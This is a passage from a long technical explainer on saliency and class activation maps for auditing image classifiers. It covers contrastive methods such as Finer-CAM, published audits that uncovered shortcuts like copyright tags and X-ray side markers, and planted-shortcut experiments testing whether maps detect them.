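Zhang and colleagues tested Finer-CAM on datasets of birds, cars, aircraft and fish. They took the image part of CLIP, a network pretrained to match images with captions, froze it, and trained a linear layer on top. They then masked the hottest 5% of pixels in each photograph and measured the relative confidence drop, which is the fall in the target class's probability minus the fall in that of the most similar class:

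(*p*_c − *p*′_c) − (*p*_d − *p*′_d)

The primes mark the probabilities after masking. A large value means the masked pixels supported the target more than its rival. For three of the datasets, *Finer-CAM* also reports how much of the map's heat fell inside a box around the object. The table compares ordinary Grad-CAM with its Finer-CAM version and adds the classifiers' accuracies from the paper's supplement.

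| Dataset | Classifier accuracy | Relative drop, Grad-CAM | Relative drop, Finer-CAM | Heat in box, Grad-CAM | Heat in box, Finer-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds-525 | 95.3% | 0.174 | 0.192 | – | – |
| CUB | 58.4% | 0.101 | 0.112 | 0.582 | 0.629 |
| Cars | 64.9% | 0.055 | 0.060 | 0.561 | 0.565 |
| Aircraft | 53.9% | 0.097 | 0.113 | 0.608 | 0.614 |
| FishVista | 64.6% | 0.177 | 0.193 | – | – |

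The gains are consistent but modest. On Birds-525, masking narrows the gap between the two classes by 19.2 percentage points instead of 17.4. Switching from Grad-CAM to LayerCAM, without comparing classes, achieves nearly as much. It narrows the gap by 18.6 points on Birds-525, and on CUB it gives a relative drop of 0.106 with 62.5% of the heat in the box. A more common measure, which tracks only the target's probability as more pixels are removed, barely changed on Birds-525 and did not change on CUB.

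Zhang and colleagues correctly reply that the common measure ignores the rival class, but the relative drop favours their method because it scores a map by much the same difference used to build it. The relative drop on Birds-525 was 0.198 when they compared the target only with the second most probable class, and 0.174, no better than Grad-CAM, when they compared it with the fourth. The classifier also got more than 40% of the CUB test photographs wrong, and the supplement shows that both kinds of map can highlight large areas away from the object when the prediction is wrong.

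Contrastive maps seem to help more when two classes are close in probability. Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, repeated Wang and Wang's experiments with a VGG-16 fine-tuned on CUB. They used photographs where the second most probable species had a probability above 10%. The ordinary maps for the top two species looked much alike, while the contrastive maps were almost complementary. When they blurred everything except the regions that supported the second species, that species' share of the pair's combined probability rose from 29% to 46% with the ordinary maps and to 76% with the contrastive ones.

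When one species dominated, keeping the supporting regions gave almost the same result with either kind of map. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that the many improbable rivals mostly cancel out in that case. That can't happen with two classes, because there is only one rival to subtract. Eriksson and colleagues also point out that the contrastive maps were bound to do well in this test, since both the maps and the test are based on the probability.

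Williamson and colleagues' method, CASE, removes the part of the target's gradient that points in the same direction as the average gradient of the classes the network most often confuses with it. In the toy network this is equivalent to *γ* of about 0.61, so the hot spot again stays in the top left. CASE's maps were more specific to the class and passed their overlap test on all four networks. However, masking the hottest pixels lowered the predicted class's probability by about as much as with Grad-CAM (0.141 against 0.136 on ResNet-50). Williamson and colleagues warn that choosing rivals from the network's errors may break down when there is little data. A handful of test photographs may produce hardly any errors.

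### What this changes for an audit

An ordinary map can brightly highlight a background that both classes share, even if it doesn't affect the choice between them, while almost hiding a background difference that does. To show both problems in one photograph, suppose the toy network has four feature maps instead of two, and each responds to one part of a tern photograph. The difference map uses *γ* = 1.

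| Part of the photograph | Value in its cell | Weight, common tern | Weight, Forster's tern | Heat, ordinary map | Heat, difference map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White body | 4 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 4 | 0.4 |
| Bill | 2 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| Water | 4 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 4 | 0 |
| Sand | 2 | 0.2 | −0.8 | 0.4 | 2 |

The water adds 1.0 to both logits and so has no effect on the choice, but it is as hot as the body in the ordinary map, and the warden might conclude that the classifier relies on it. The sand accounts for 0.5 of the 1.1 by which the logits now differ, as much as the bill does, yet most people would overlook it because it has only a tenth of the maximum heat. At the default *γ* of 0.6, the four cells have values of 1.84, 1.6, 1.6 and 1.36, in the order of the table. The water is still bright and the sand is the faintest of the four, so the warden should set *γ* to 1 for an audit of two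 classes.

In one CUB photograph, Grad-CAM highlighted the beach behind the bird and Finer-CAM suppressed it. Zhang and colleagues describe this background heat as noise and note that it disappears when the rival class is associated with a similar background. If the rival class usually appeared against other backgrounds, a faithful difference map should still highlight the beach. That would lower the share of heat inside the bounding box, so Finer-CAM's higher scores in the table do not show that it is better at revealing shortcuts.

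Eriksson and colleagues give an opposite example, a CUB photograph for which the contrastive map for the top species concentrated on a few spots in the background. This suggested to them that the network might be using something other than the bird, but they did not check by changing those spots.

### Asking why one class and not another

*Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks* (2020) adapted Grad-CAM to the question "Why P, rather than Q?". In *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026) argue that many disputes about localisation maps arise because nobody has specified which question a map should answer. They distinguish questions about one class ("why a husky?") from contrastive questions ("why a husky and not a shih-tzu?") and from questions about a group of classes ("why a dog?"). Each type of question needs its own map and its own test.

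The Contrastive Contrastivity Score (CCS) tests a map of why the network ranks one single class, B, above another, A. It blacks out the highest-valued 10% of pixels in the map, then 20%, and so on up to 90%, and summarises the probability of A minus that of B over all the steps. The score is high if removing the marked regions shifts the prediction towards A. A second score, Class Group Contrastivity (CGC), tests maps of why the network ranked one class above the rest of its group. It averages the fall in that class's probability and the mean rise in the others'. Two further scores cover whole groups, such as cars in general, or cars as opposed to trucks.

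On ImageNet with a ResNet-50, the contrastive version of Grad-CAM had a CCS of 22.6 and integrated gradients had 13.5. Iterated integrated attributions, which extends integrated gradients to several layers, scored highest, at 25.1. On ViT-B, a contrastive Grad-CAM scored 12.5, the lowest of five methods. Elisha and colleagues tested each method in a version suited to the question, so these scores rank the methods but do not show how much worse an ordinary map would have done. The CGC scores were much lower, at 4.5 for Grad-CAM on the ResNet-50. Elisha and colleagues take this as a sign that it is hard to explain what separates one class from all its close relatives, although the CCS and CGC formulas differ too much for a direct comparison.

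The metrics are still in dispute. *Counterfactual-based Saliency Map* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) used a Class Deviation Score, which Elisha and colleagues criticise because it tracks the target class but not the rival. Iterated integrated attributions came only third on the ResNet-50 by another earlier contrastive metric. Elisha and colleagues see this as a fault in the earlier metric, but it could equally be a reason to doubt the new ones. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 57 papers on such maps and found that they often used different protocols to measure faithfulness and localisation. A good score on one contrastive metric is therefore limited evidence that a map is right.

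### What a difference map still cannot show

Like an ordinary map, a difference map shows where the evidence is but not what it is. Subtraction can also cancel out evidence within a cell. If the wing pattern favours common tern by 0.5 and the tint of the same feathers favours Forster's tern by 0.5, the cell shows no heat, even though changing either cue would change the result.

Setting negative values to zero now hides the evidence for the other class. The warden can recover it by making a second map with the two logits swapped, as in the Finer-CAM supplement, or by keeping the negative values. Rescaling still hides how large the difference is. The grid is as coarse as before, so subtracting the logits will not separate the bill from the black cap if they share a cell.

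*DiffCAM* (2025) compares a photograph with a reference group of real photographs instead of with a rival class's logit. The warden could use it to compare a Forster's tern with all the common terns in the collection, or with other Forster's terns. But if each species' photographs come from a few outings, the comparison would probably pick up differences between the outings as well as between the birds.

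Cues that work by being absent, such as missing reeds, also remain invisible in the difference map. They affect the class scores through the constants *b*_c and *b*_d, and the difference between these constants has no position in the image.

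## What audits of trained classifiers have reported

Despite these limits, people have used maps to find real shortcuts, such as the copyright tag on photographs of horses. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) examined two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs of 20 kinds of object. One was a network pretrained on ImageNet that they had fine-tuned on about 11,500 photographs from a later edition of the collection. The other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older kind of model that describes the edges in small patches of the image, summarises these descriptions for several fixed areas, and passes the summaries to a linear classifier. The two were about equally good at picking out horses. Average precision was 81.6% for the network and 80.5% for the Fisher vector classifier.

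Layer-wise relevance propagation produced quite different maps for the network and the Fisher vector classifier. In one photograph, the network's map highlighted the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's map highlighted a copyright tag in the lower left corner. Lapuschkin and colleagues then searched the collection and found such tags on about a fifth of the horse photographs, which came from the same website. Researchers had used the collection as a benchmark for almost a decade without noticing the tags.

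Researchers edited the photographs to confirm that the classifier relied on the tag. When they removed the tag, the Fisher vector classifier no longer detected the horse, while the network's output hardly changed. When they added the tag to a picture of a sports car on a meadow, the Fisher vector classifier labelled it a horse. Later work has challenged the usual interpretation of the heat on the tag, but the edits provide separate evidence because their effect can be measured from the classifier's outputs without a map.

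The fine-tuned network ignored the tag, so the example is less relevant to the warden than its fame suggests. Lapuschkin and colleagues suggest that pretraining helped, since ImageNet includes zebras and a class of chestnut horses. They also suggest that the Fisher vector classifier could easily put weight on one corner because it uses fixed areas of the image. They did not test these explanations separately.

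Lapuschkin and colleagues also used maps to check whether the network relied on show-jumping hurdles to recognise horses. Both the network and the Fisher vector classifier recognised horses more reliably in photographs with hurdles. The Fisher vector classifier's maps marked the hurdles, but the network's maps marked the horse and rider in mid-jump, so they concluded that the network was not using the hurdles. They based this conclusion on the maps, without the kind of edit that settled the question of the tag.

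### Grouping the maps by computer

Reading maps one at a time is slow, so Lapuschkin and colleagues developed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which sorts them into groups. SpRAy takes a map for every photograph of a class and shrinks each one to 20 by 20 cells, or a list of 400 numbers. It then links each map to the *k* most similar maps, where *k* is the logarithm of the number of maps (about 5 for 100 maps).

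The number of groups comes from a matrix called the Laplacian. Let *w*ᵢⱼ be 1 if maps *i* and *j* are linked and 0 otherwise, and let *d*ᵢ be the number of links map *i* has. The Laplacian has *d*ᵢ on its diagonal and −*w*ᵢⱼ everywhere else. An eigenvalue of a matrix is the factor by which the matrix scales a vector whose direction it leaves unchanged. For the Laplacian, the number of zero eigenvalues equals the number of groups with no links between them.

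Suppose there are four maps, two with heat in a corner and two with heat on the horse, and each is linked only to the one like it. The Laplacian's eigenvalues are 0, 0, 2 and 2, and the two zeros indicate two groups. If one more link joins the two pairs, the eigenvalues become 0, 0.59, 2 and 3.41. Only one is now zero, but the second is small and the larger jump after it still suggests two groups. Groups of real maps are rarely fully separate, so the analyst looks for such a jump. A clustering algorithm then assigns the maps to groups, and a person examines some from each group. Lapuschkin and colleagues used a rescaled Laplacian, which allows comparisons between classes of different sizes.

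SpRAy sorted the Fisher vector classifier's horse maps into four groups: (1) horses with riders, (2) hurdles and other riding scenery, (3) tags in upright photographs, and (4) tags in wide photographs. The tag probably formed two groups because SpRAy compares maps cell by cell, and the tag falls in different cells in upright and wide photographs. A cue that appeared in a different place in every photograph might not form a group.

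Lapuschkin and colleagues already knew about the tag, so finding it again was mainly a check on the method. Their finding about aeroplanes was new and concerned the fine-tuned network. This network accepts only square images, so they had padded each photograph by repeating its border pixels. For a photograph of an aeroplane in flight, this usually adds plain blue strips above and below. SpRAy separated out a small group of aeroplane maps with heat on the top and bottom edges, a pattern the researchers had missed when they read the maps for all 20 classes by eye.

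They tested the finding by cropping the photographs or filling them out in other ways. For aeroplane photographs, every alternative lowered the average aeroplane score. Random noise lowered it most, and sky blue lowered it less than a random colour or cropping did. For photographs of other things, adding strips of a suitable plain colour raised the aeroplane score, more so at the top and bottom than at the sides. The network had therefore learned to treat plain, sky-coloured edges as evidence of an aeroplane. These edges were probably not its main evidence, since its aeroplane maps were generally concentrated on the aeroplanes.

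This case is closer to the warden's, because it involves a fine-tuned network and a background colour. If the warden's software pads photographs in the same way, it will add strips the colour of reeds or sand around the terns. But the network in this case had thousands of training photographs, and aeroplanes look nothing like the other 19 classes. SpRAy would also have far fewer maps to group in the warden's collection. With thirty maps per species, a group might contain only three or four, and it would be hard to tell whether they were alike by chance.

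### Chest X-rays and COVID-19

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, examined a shortcut created by combining two sources of images. They used the same method as several published COVID-19 detectors, fine-tuning DenseNet-121, a convolutional network pretrained on ImageNet. The images without COVID-19 came from a collection of 112,120 X-rays from a single US hospital, and those with COVID-19 came from a collection of 408 X-rays gathered from scientific publications and websites. Any systematic difference between the two sources therefore predicted the label perfectly.

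The networks did well on new images from the same sources but lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from Spanish hospitals. Training on the Spanish images and testing on the first set gave the same pattern, even though the Spanish images of patients with and without COVID-19 all came from one region.

DeGrave and colleagues made maps with Expected Gradients, which averages integrated gradients over many baseline images. The maps marked some areas in the lungs, where signs of the disease would be. But they also frequently marked the letters that label the patient's left or right side, and the style of these letters differed between the sources. Other maps marked arrows, the edges of the image or the outline of the heart. For one patient with COVID-19, the map marked only the diaphragm.

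DeGrave and colleagues tested the letters by swapping them between an X-ray of a patient with COVID-19 and one of a patient without it. For the patient without COVID-19, the network's log odds of the disease rose by 13.85, which multiplies the odds by about a million. For the patient with COVID-19, they fell by 5.63, which divides the odds by about 280. Since any edit might disturb a network, they also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None of these lowered the log odds for the patient with COVID-19 by more than the letters had, and only four raised the log odds for the other patient by more. They ran a similar test on the shoulders, which tended to appear higher in the images with COVID-19. Moving a healthy patient's shoulders to the top corners raised the log odds by 6.57, and again only four of 1,000 random patches had a larger effect.

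This is stronger evidence than the horse edits because it includes a comparison with random patches. But the figures come from individual X-rays, so they show that the letters can change a diagnosis, not how much of the networks' accuracy depended on them.

DeGrave and colleagues also trained a separate image generator to turn X-rays without COVID-19 into ones that looked as if they had it, and the reverse. The generator changed the lungs, but often also the letters and the brightness at the borders. The classifiers reliably assigned the altered images to the new class, so its changes included most of the features they relied on. The difference in patients' positions appeared in both datasets, so a classifier could use it and still do well on images from other hospitals. DeGrave and colleagues concluded that only a minority of the classifiers' performance came from signs of the disease.

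In a later comparison of COVID-19 detectors, *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays* (2024), Grad-CAM maps mostly marked the lower lungs and the margins of the heart. Finer maps of the same network, based on pixel gradients, also marked monitor wires, breathing tubes and annotations. The study describes this as possible reliance on shortcuts, which the maps alone cannot confirm. It also suggests that someone who looked only at Grad-CAM could have missed the wires.

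### Skin lesions

Skin lesions, like the terns, can be hard to tell apart, because a harmless mole can closely resemble a melanoma. Many classifiers learn from the ISIC archive, which contained over 23,000 close-up photographs when *Quantifying acceptable artefact ranges for dermatologic classification algorithms* described it. Several thousand of the mole photographs also show large coloured disks beside the mole. Early experiments showed that the networks were using the disks as cues, so the researchers cropped the photographs by hand.

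Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021), in *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models*, studied a VGG-16 trained to diagnose skin cancer and developed a way to detect and measure its reliance on known artefacts. *Special Issue on "Advances in Skin Lesion Image Analysis"*, which summarises their work, reports that colour calibration charts (probably the same disks) made the network's predictions unreliable. Inpainting the images, which replaces part of a picture with generated content, largely removed the shortcut. Besides offering a remedy, this supports the conclusion that the network relied on the charts, because the problem shrank when the charts no longer separated the classes.

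The suspicion here came from the photographs, since anyone who scrolls through enough of the archive will see the disks. The warden can look through sixty photographs in a few minutes and would notice a disk or a copyright tag without a map. Maps would be most useful for cues that people overlook even when they examine every photograph.

Ink marks are another visible cue. *Discrimination Between Invasive and In Situ Melanomas Using Clinical Close-Up Images* cites a network that rated several harmless moles as more dangerous when they had surgical markings beside them. The study kept such markings in its own photographs, arguing that they mattered less because every lesion in its collection was a melanoma that needed surgery. This is reasonable if surgeons mark invasive and in situ melanomas equally often, but the study acknowledges a theoretical risk that they do not.

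### Diseased leaves

The most informative tests on leaf photographs did not use maps. Noyan, for example, classified PlantVillage photographs from eight background pixels. In *A Dataset-Centric Benchmark of Deep Learning Methods for Grape Leaf Disease Classification*, Canoski, Spasev and colleagues (2026) trained Swin-Tiny, a vision transformer, on PlantVillage's 4,062 photographs of grape leaves, which cover three diseases and healthy leaves. The model correctly labelled 99.8% of the held-out PlantVillage photographs, but only 16.7% of those in GVLiD, a dataset photographed in vineyards. Random guessing among the four classes would give 25%.

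The same network scored 100% on two other datasets, but one of them, New Plant Diseases, contains all of PlantVillage's grape photographs, and the other consists of photographs that are also in PlantVillage. So these scores don't show that it had learned the diseases.

The failure on GVLiD does not show which cue the network had learned, because the vineyard photographs differ from the training photographs in background, lighting and leaf position, and the symptoms may look different too. Confirming a particular shortcut would require changing one of these at a time. A network trained on GVLiD also did badly on the other datasets, scoring 27–33%.

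### Routine practice

Most applied studies use maps in a much more limited way. In *A Compact and Efficient 1.251 Million Parameter Machine Learning CNN Model PD36-C*, Sherifi, Rustemi and colleagues (2026) trained a small network from scratch on New Plant Diseases, a dataset of about 87,900 photographs in 38 classes. The network reached 99.5% accuracy on validation images. The Grad-CAM maps they show for four correctly classified leaves highlight visible spots or discoloured patches, and they take this as confirmation that the network's decisions are "grounded in pathologically relevant visual features".

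Four maps are very weak evidence for a claim about the whole classifier. Twelve of the 38 classes are healthy leaves, which have no spots to highlight, so the examples don't show how the network recognises those classes. The dataset also includes PlantVillage photographs, whose backgrounds carry information about the label. Sherifi and colleagues also show maps for some misclassified images, where the heat was either spread across the leaf or on symptoms that resemble another disease. They plausibly treat these as signs of difficult classes, but they could also have used them to look for shortcuts.

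Canoski and colleagues show a single map, of a leaf that a ResNet-50 correctly classified as having downy mildew, with a probability of 92.9%. Most of the heat is on the middle of the leaf, including the discoloured part. They call the map an illustration and point out that one example cannot show that the network consistently uses relevant evidence. They chose the ResNet-50 partly because its maps were coherent and easy to interpret, although its accuracy on that dataset was the joint lowest of the ten networks. Choosing a network for its clear maps is sensible when the aim is to illustrate the method, but it would be a poor way to select evidence.

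In *Estimating and abstracting the 3D structure of feline bones using neural networks*, Čavojská, Petrasch and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned several pretrained networks to distinguish the thigh bones of 29 cats, which are very hard to tell apart. They generated 900 artificial X-ray images of each bone from a CT scan, varying the angle and exposure. Under the heading "Attention map visualization shows no dataset deficiencies", they present one Grad-CAM map per bone. In almost all of the maps, the hottest region overlaps a bone, and none suggests that the network was using the crop boxes around the bones. They call this a coarse indication, but still conclude that they don't need to extend the dataset.

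The maps came from a VGG-16 with a validation accuracy of 63%, while two other networks reached 100%. A more accurate network might have used different cues. All 900 images of a bone also came from a single scan, so the network could have recognised the bone by that scan's noise or resolution. Better maps would not have revealed this, because the heat would still fall on the bone itself. Another part of the study gives better evidence that the features reflect shape. A differently trained network matched bones it had not seen in training to similar known ones, and the matched shapes differed from the true ones by 1.08 mm on average.

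Captions sometimes contain stronger conclusions than the main text supports. In *Human-level COVID-19 diagnosis from low-dose CT scans* (2022), the captions present maps of one pneumonia slice and two COVID-19 slices as evidence that the model attends to relevant locations.

Gozzi, Giacomello and colleagues (2022), in *Image Embeddings Extracted from CNNs Outperform Other Transfer Learning Approaches*, used 941 chest X-rays from their own hospital and seven networks trained on a large public collection. Citing DeGrave and colleagues' warning about single examples, they averaged Grad-CAM maps over two random batches of 200 X-rays. The maps generally highlighted the lungs, and they saw no sign of shortcuts at the borders. Random selection is a clear improvement, but averaging can hide rare cues. A tag highlighted at full strength in one X-ray out of ten, and not at all in the rest, would appear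 in the average at a tenth of that strength.

Gozzi and colleagues also compared the maps with regions drawn by a radiologist. On average, the maps covered 75% of the radiologist's region. This measure does not count highlighting outside the region, so a map could score 100% and still highlight a side marker. They also reported one case in which the network correctly detected a pacemaker, but the map highlighted the wires in the heart and didn't match the device well. The wires are part of the implant, so they may be a legitimate cue.

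Some researchers now also use maps during training. Batchuluun, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial CAM Guidance for Chest X-Ray Classification*, train a classifier to produce maps that resemble outlines of the lungs. This may reduce the classifier's reliance on the background, but heat on the lungs is then no longer independent evidence of that reduction. They therefore also measure how often predictions change when the area around the lungs changes.

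### Why these reports give no success rate

The horse and aeroplane cases show that maps can lead people to shortcuts they had not noticed. Nobody can say how often this happens, because that would require counting all the audited classifiers that had shortcuts, including those whose maps looked fine. A study that found nothing suspicious may also mention its maps in only a sentence or not at all. False alarms probably go unreported too, since there is little to publish when someone removes a highlighted watermark and the score stays the same. The aeroplane case is unusual because the researchers recorded that they had missed the shortcut when they read the maps by eye.

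A biased classifier can also produce maps that look right. In *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19*, Bassi and Attux report maps that marked areas radiologists had also identified as potentially important for COVID-19, but their experiments on internal and external data showed a bias in the database. Without the external images, readers might have taken the maps as confirmation that the classifier had learned signs of the disease.

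The well-known classifier that separated huskies from wolves by the snow was trained on photographs chosen to produce that shortcut, so it does not count as an audit success.

The shortcuts that maps did reveal (the copyright tag, the side markers and the blue strips) are all outside the object, and each tends to appear in the same part of the image. They are therefore easy to see on a map and easy to recognise as wrong. A grey tint on a tern's wing is neither, so maps could have found many such shortcuts and still be useless for finding a tint.

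## Experiments with planted shortcuts: does the map find them?

Experimenters can measure how often maps miss a shortcut by planting one. They add a cue such as a watermark to the training images of one class, show that the trained network depends on it, and check whether the maps mark its location. Audits of real classifiers cannot show how often maps miss a shortcut.

### Proving that the network depends on the cue

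Even if every photograph of a common tern has a watermark printed on it, a network may not use the watermark, because the bill also predicts the label. If the network used the bill, heat on the bill would be correct, but experimenters who expected heat on the watermark would wrongly conclude that the map had failed. Zhou and colleagues found this flaw in an experiment that Julius Adebayo and others published in 2020, in which the background perfectly predicted whether a photograph showed a dog or a bird. The experimenters had assumed that a correct map would mark only the background, but a network trained on those images was accurate on the animals alone and on the backgrounds alone, so the correct place for the heat was unknown. Cutting a dog out of a photograph also leaves a dog-shaped hole in the background, which a network can use.

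To make the bird itself useless as evidence, Zhou and colleagues keep each photograph's true label with probability *r* and otherwise swap it for the other species' label. They then add the cue to every photograph in one of the two new classes. If a network ignores the cue, its expected accuracy is at most the larger of *r* and 1 − *r*. With *r* = 0.5, the new labels are random, so such a network would score about 50%. Its probability of scoring at least 95% on a test set of 200 photographs is about 10⁻⁴⁴, so a network that scores 95% must be using the cue.

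The classifier may also be using the cue's absence. If one class has a watermark along the top edge and the other has none, an empty top edge identifies the second class, so heat there is correct. The experiment therefore counts heat anywhere the cue could have appeared, in photographs with and without it.

Even when a network is known to depend on a planted cue, it may use only part of it. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network on artificial images in which objects in the centre and at the edge were both meant to determine the class. The network reached 100% accuracy using only the objects at the edge. A map that leaves part of a planted cue dark may therefore be right. This matters for tests that compare a map with the whole cue. It does not affect Zhou and colleagues' test, which measures how much of the heat falls inside the altered region, not how much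 of the region is hot.

### Similar birds with altered photographs

Zhou and colleagues found similar species by training a ResNet-34 on the CUB birds and picking the four pairs it confused most, including the common tern and Forster's tern. They collected 1,200 new photographs of each species from Flickr and used 1,000 of them for training. Their five cues imitate accidents that could happen when someone collects photographs.

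| Cue | Alteration | Accident it imitates |
|---|---|---|
| Blur | Blurs everything outside a circle | Camera movement or artistic editing |
| Brightness | Darkens a central circle, most strongly in the middle | Time of day or artificial light |
| Hue shift | Changes the colours in a vertical stripe | Errors in converting between colour formats |
| Pixel noise | Replaces random pixels in a vertical stripe | Lossy compression or lost data |
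| Watermark | Prints "IMG" and four digits at a random place in a rectangle | A photographer's or organisation's mark |

In the main experiment, they trained 100 networks, each on a random pair of similar species and a random cue, with *r* = 0.5. They made maps with plain gradients, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP. If *s*ᵢ is the value that a map gives to pixel *i*, the share of attribution inside the altered region *R* is

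share = Σ_{i in R} |*s*ᵢ| / Σᵢ |*s*ᵢ|

Seventy of the 100 networks passed 95% accuracy. Since these networks relied almost entirely on the cue, the share inside the region should have been close to 100%, whatever the region's size. No method achieved this consistently. SHAP did best, averaging 69% where the region covered 40% of the image. A map of random values would have averaged 40%, so SHAP got about halfway from chance to 100%.

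The maps also often worked better when the cue was the presence of a watermark than when it was the absence of one. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the network detects the watermark and defaults to the other class when there is none, so a map for that other class has nothing to mark, as with the missing reeds. They also point out that LIME can easily hide a watermark but can't easily create one.

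### Hue and brightness

Of the planted cues, hue and brightness are the most like an overcast afternoon, and the networks learned both. Zhou and colleagues checked the maps at intermediate stages of training. A rise in accuracy meant that the network was relying more on the cue, so the share of attribution should have risen too. The rise was clearest for SHAP with the watermark. For hue and brightness, the trend was slight or noisy with every method.

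Strengthening these two cues did not consistently raise any method's share either. The hue shift ranged from 5% to 25% of the full range of hues, and the dimming from 10% to 30% of the brightness scale, while the altered region stayed the same. The dimming affected the centre of the photograph, where the bird usually is, so even a perfect map would have put the heat on the bird.

A real network would probably use both the bird and the cue. To imitate this, Zhou and colleagues raised *r* from 0.5 towards 1, so that the species became informative again. The Shapley value gives one definition of the credit that the cue then deserves. It averages the accuracy the cue adds when the network has no other information and the accuracy it adds when the network already has the rest of the photograph. For a nearly perfect network, the first gain is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 and the second is at least 1 − *r*. Their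 average, divided by the total gain of 0.5, gives

share for the cue ≥ 1.5 − *r*

With *r* = 0.8, for example, the cue should get at least 70% of the credit. In 120 further networks, all above 95% accuracy, the share of credit SHAP gave the watermark fell as *r* rose, as it should. Plain gradients followed the predicted range only in photographs with the watermark. The other cues showed no such trend, even with SHAP, which is meant to approximate Shapley values. A network should also need the cue less when the species are distinct, such as the common tern and the fish crow, but the maps showed no clear difference between distinct and similar species.

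### How much of the failure is due to the measure

When the cue is small, a Grad-CAM map that most people would call right can still have far less than 100% of its heat inside the cue. Suppose a cue fills exactly one cell of the 7 by 7 grid, and the map correctly has heat only in that cell. Linear interpolation spreads the heat into the neighbouring cells. Only 75% of it stays within the cell's width and 75% within its height, which leaves 0.75 × 0.75, or about 56%, inside the cue.

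*AttributionLab* describes the same effect in a network whose weights the researchers had all set by hand. The network counts the pixels of certain colours, so they knew which pixels mattered. Grad-CAM marked most of the pixels that supported the network's answer, but enlarging the map blurred it and highlighted other pixels too. Grad-CAM still passed the test, which compared its map with a blurred version of the correct one. Integrated gradients failed with a black baseline but passed when the baseline matched the background, a grey only slightly lighter than black. A hand-set network is simpler than a trained one, but the result shows that a small change in a setting can decide whether a method passes.

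Coarseness doesn't explain all of Zhou and colleagues' results, because SHAP and plain gradients, which work at full resolution, also fell short. Another reason for caution in applying the figures to the warden is that the networks started from random weights and had 2,000 training photographs for each pair of species. A pretrained network already has filters that respond to birds, which might draw the heat onto the bird even when the decision depends on a stripe. It might also have cleaner filters for lettering, which would make a watermark easier to find. The experiment doesn't show which effect would be larger.

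### Cues the auditor does not know about

Zhou and colleagues knew which part of the image to check on the map, but an auditor usually doesn't. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) consider an engineer who receives a network for diagnosing knee arthritis and doesn't know that it relies on hospital tags. Their experiments cover networks that sort hand X-rays into five age groups, knee X-rays into five grades of arthritis, and photographs of dogs into ten breeds. In each experiment they planted one of three cues in a single class: a small tag reading "MGH", vertical stripes, or a blurred background.

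To test for dependence, they took images without the cue that a network had assigned to other classes, added the cue, and counted how many switched to the cue's class. They called a network dependent if more than 85% switched. Ordinary networks, for comparison, had to stay below 10% for every cue and class. Their tests of the maps use the structural similarity index, which is 1 for two identical images and near 0 for unrelated ones. They treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. The three main scores are:

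- The known-cue score compares a dependent network's map of an image that contains the cue with an ideal map that marks only the cue. A high score is good.
- The unknown-cue score compares the maps of a dependent network and an ordinary one for images without the cue. A high score is bad, because someone who saw only such images would notice nothing unusual.
- The false-alarm score compares the maps of the same two kinds of network for images with the cue. A high score is bad, because the map of a network that ignores the cue then looks like the map of one that relies on it.

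The table gives the range of scores for plain gradients, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients.

| Images | Cue | Known-cue score | Unknown-cue score | False-alarm score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hands | Tag | 0.65–0.67 | 0.35–0.39 | 0.51–0.55 |
| Knees | Tag | 0.47–0.51 | 0.32–0.35 | 0.45–0.47 |
| Dogs | Tag | 0.71–0.79 | 0.39–0.42 | 0.59–0.68 |
| Hands | Blur | 0.19–0.21 | 0.24–0.29 | 0.47–0.49 |
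| Knees | Blur | 0.13–0.18 | 0.22–0.27 | 0.33–0.38 |
| Dogs | Blur | 0.29–0.31 | 0.33–0.38 | 0.47–0.56 |

Adebayo and colleagues also tested guided backpropagation, a version of the gradient method that discards negative values on the way back through the network. It had the highest known-cue scores for the tag (0.76 to 0.88), but also the highest false-alarm scores (0.68 to 0.73). They did not test Grad-CAM, so these figures do not apply directly to the method the warden is most likely to use.

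The maps marked the tag and stripes fairly well when the experimenters knew about them, but did not mark the blur. For hands with a blurred background, the integrated-gradients map of a network that relied on the blur had a similarity of only 0.19 to the ideal map, but 0.47 to the map of a network that ignored the blur. TCAV, which tests for a concept supplied by the user, also detected reliance on the tag and stripes but did poorly on the blur.

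The finding about blur is less certain than it looks. The ideal map used for scoring marks the whole blurred background, but a network could detect the blur from a few places where sharp edges would normally be. By the argument in *AttributionLab*, a faithful map would then mark only those places and get a low score. Another table in the appendix of the Adebayo paper gives similarities of 0.49 to 0.92 for blur on hand X-rays, in what appears to be the same comparison. The two sets of figures differ by too much for random variation between training runs to explain.

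The unknown-cue scores are even harder to interpret. Scores of 0.22 to 0.42 indicate weak similarity, so the maps of dependent and ordinary networks did differ on images without the cue. Adebayo and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the methods could not reliably reveal an unknown cue. The scores alone do not establish this, but it is plausible, because an auditor has only one network and no ordinary version to compare it with, and because two ordinary networks trained with different seeds may also have different maps. In their study with 200 participants, people who had not heard about the cue did not conclusively reject the dependent networks with any method.

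The false-alarm scores were generally higher than the unknown-cue scores. The dog photographs also raise doubts about the success with tags, because the maps for networks that ignored the tag still had a similarity of 0.73 to 0.81 to the ideal tag map, compared with 0.71 to 0.88 for networks that relied on it. The similarity index may be high because large areas are dark in both maps. Whatever the reason, a high known-cue score on these photographs hardly distinguishes a network that uses the tag from one that doesn't.

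### Traces that a computer can detect

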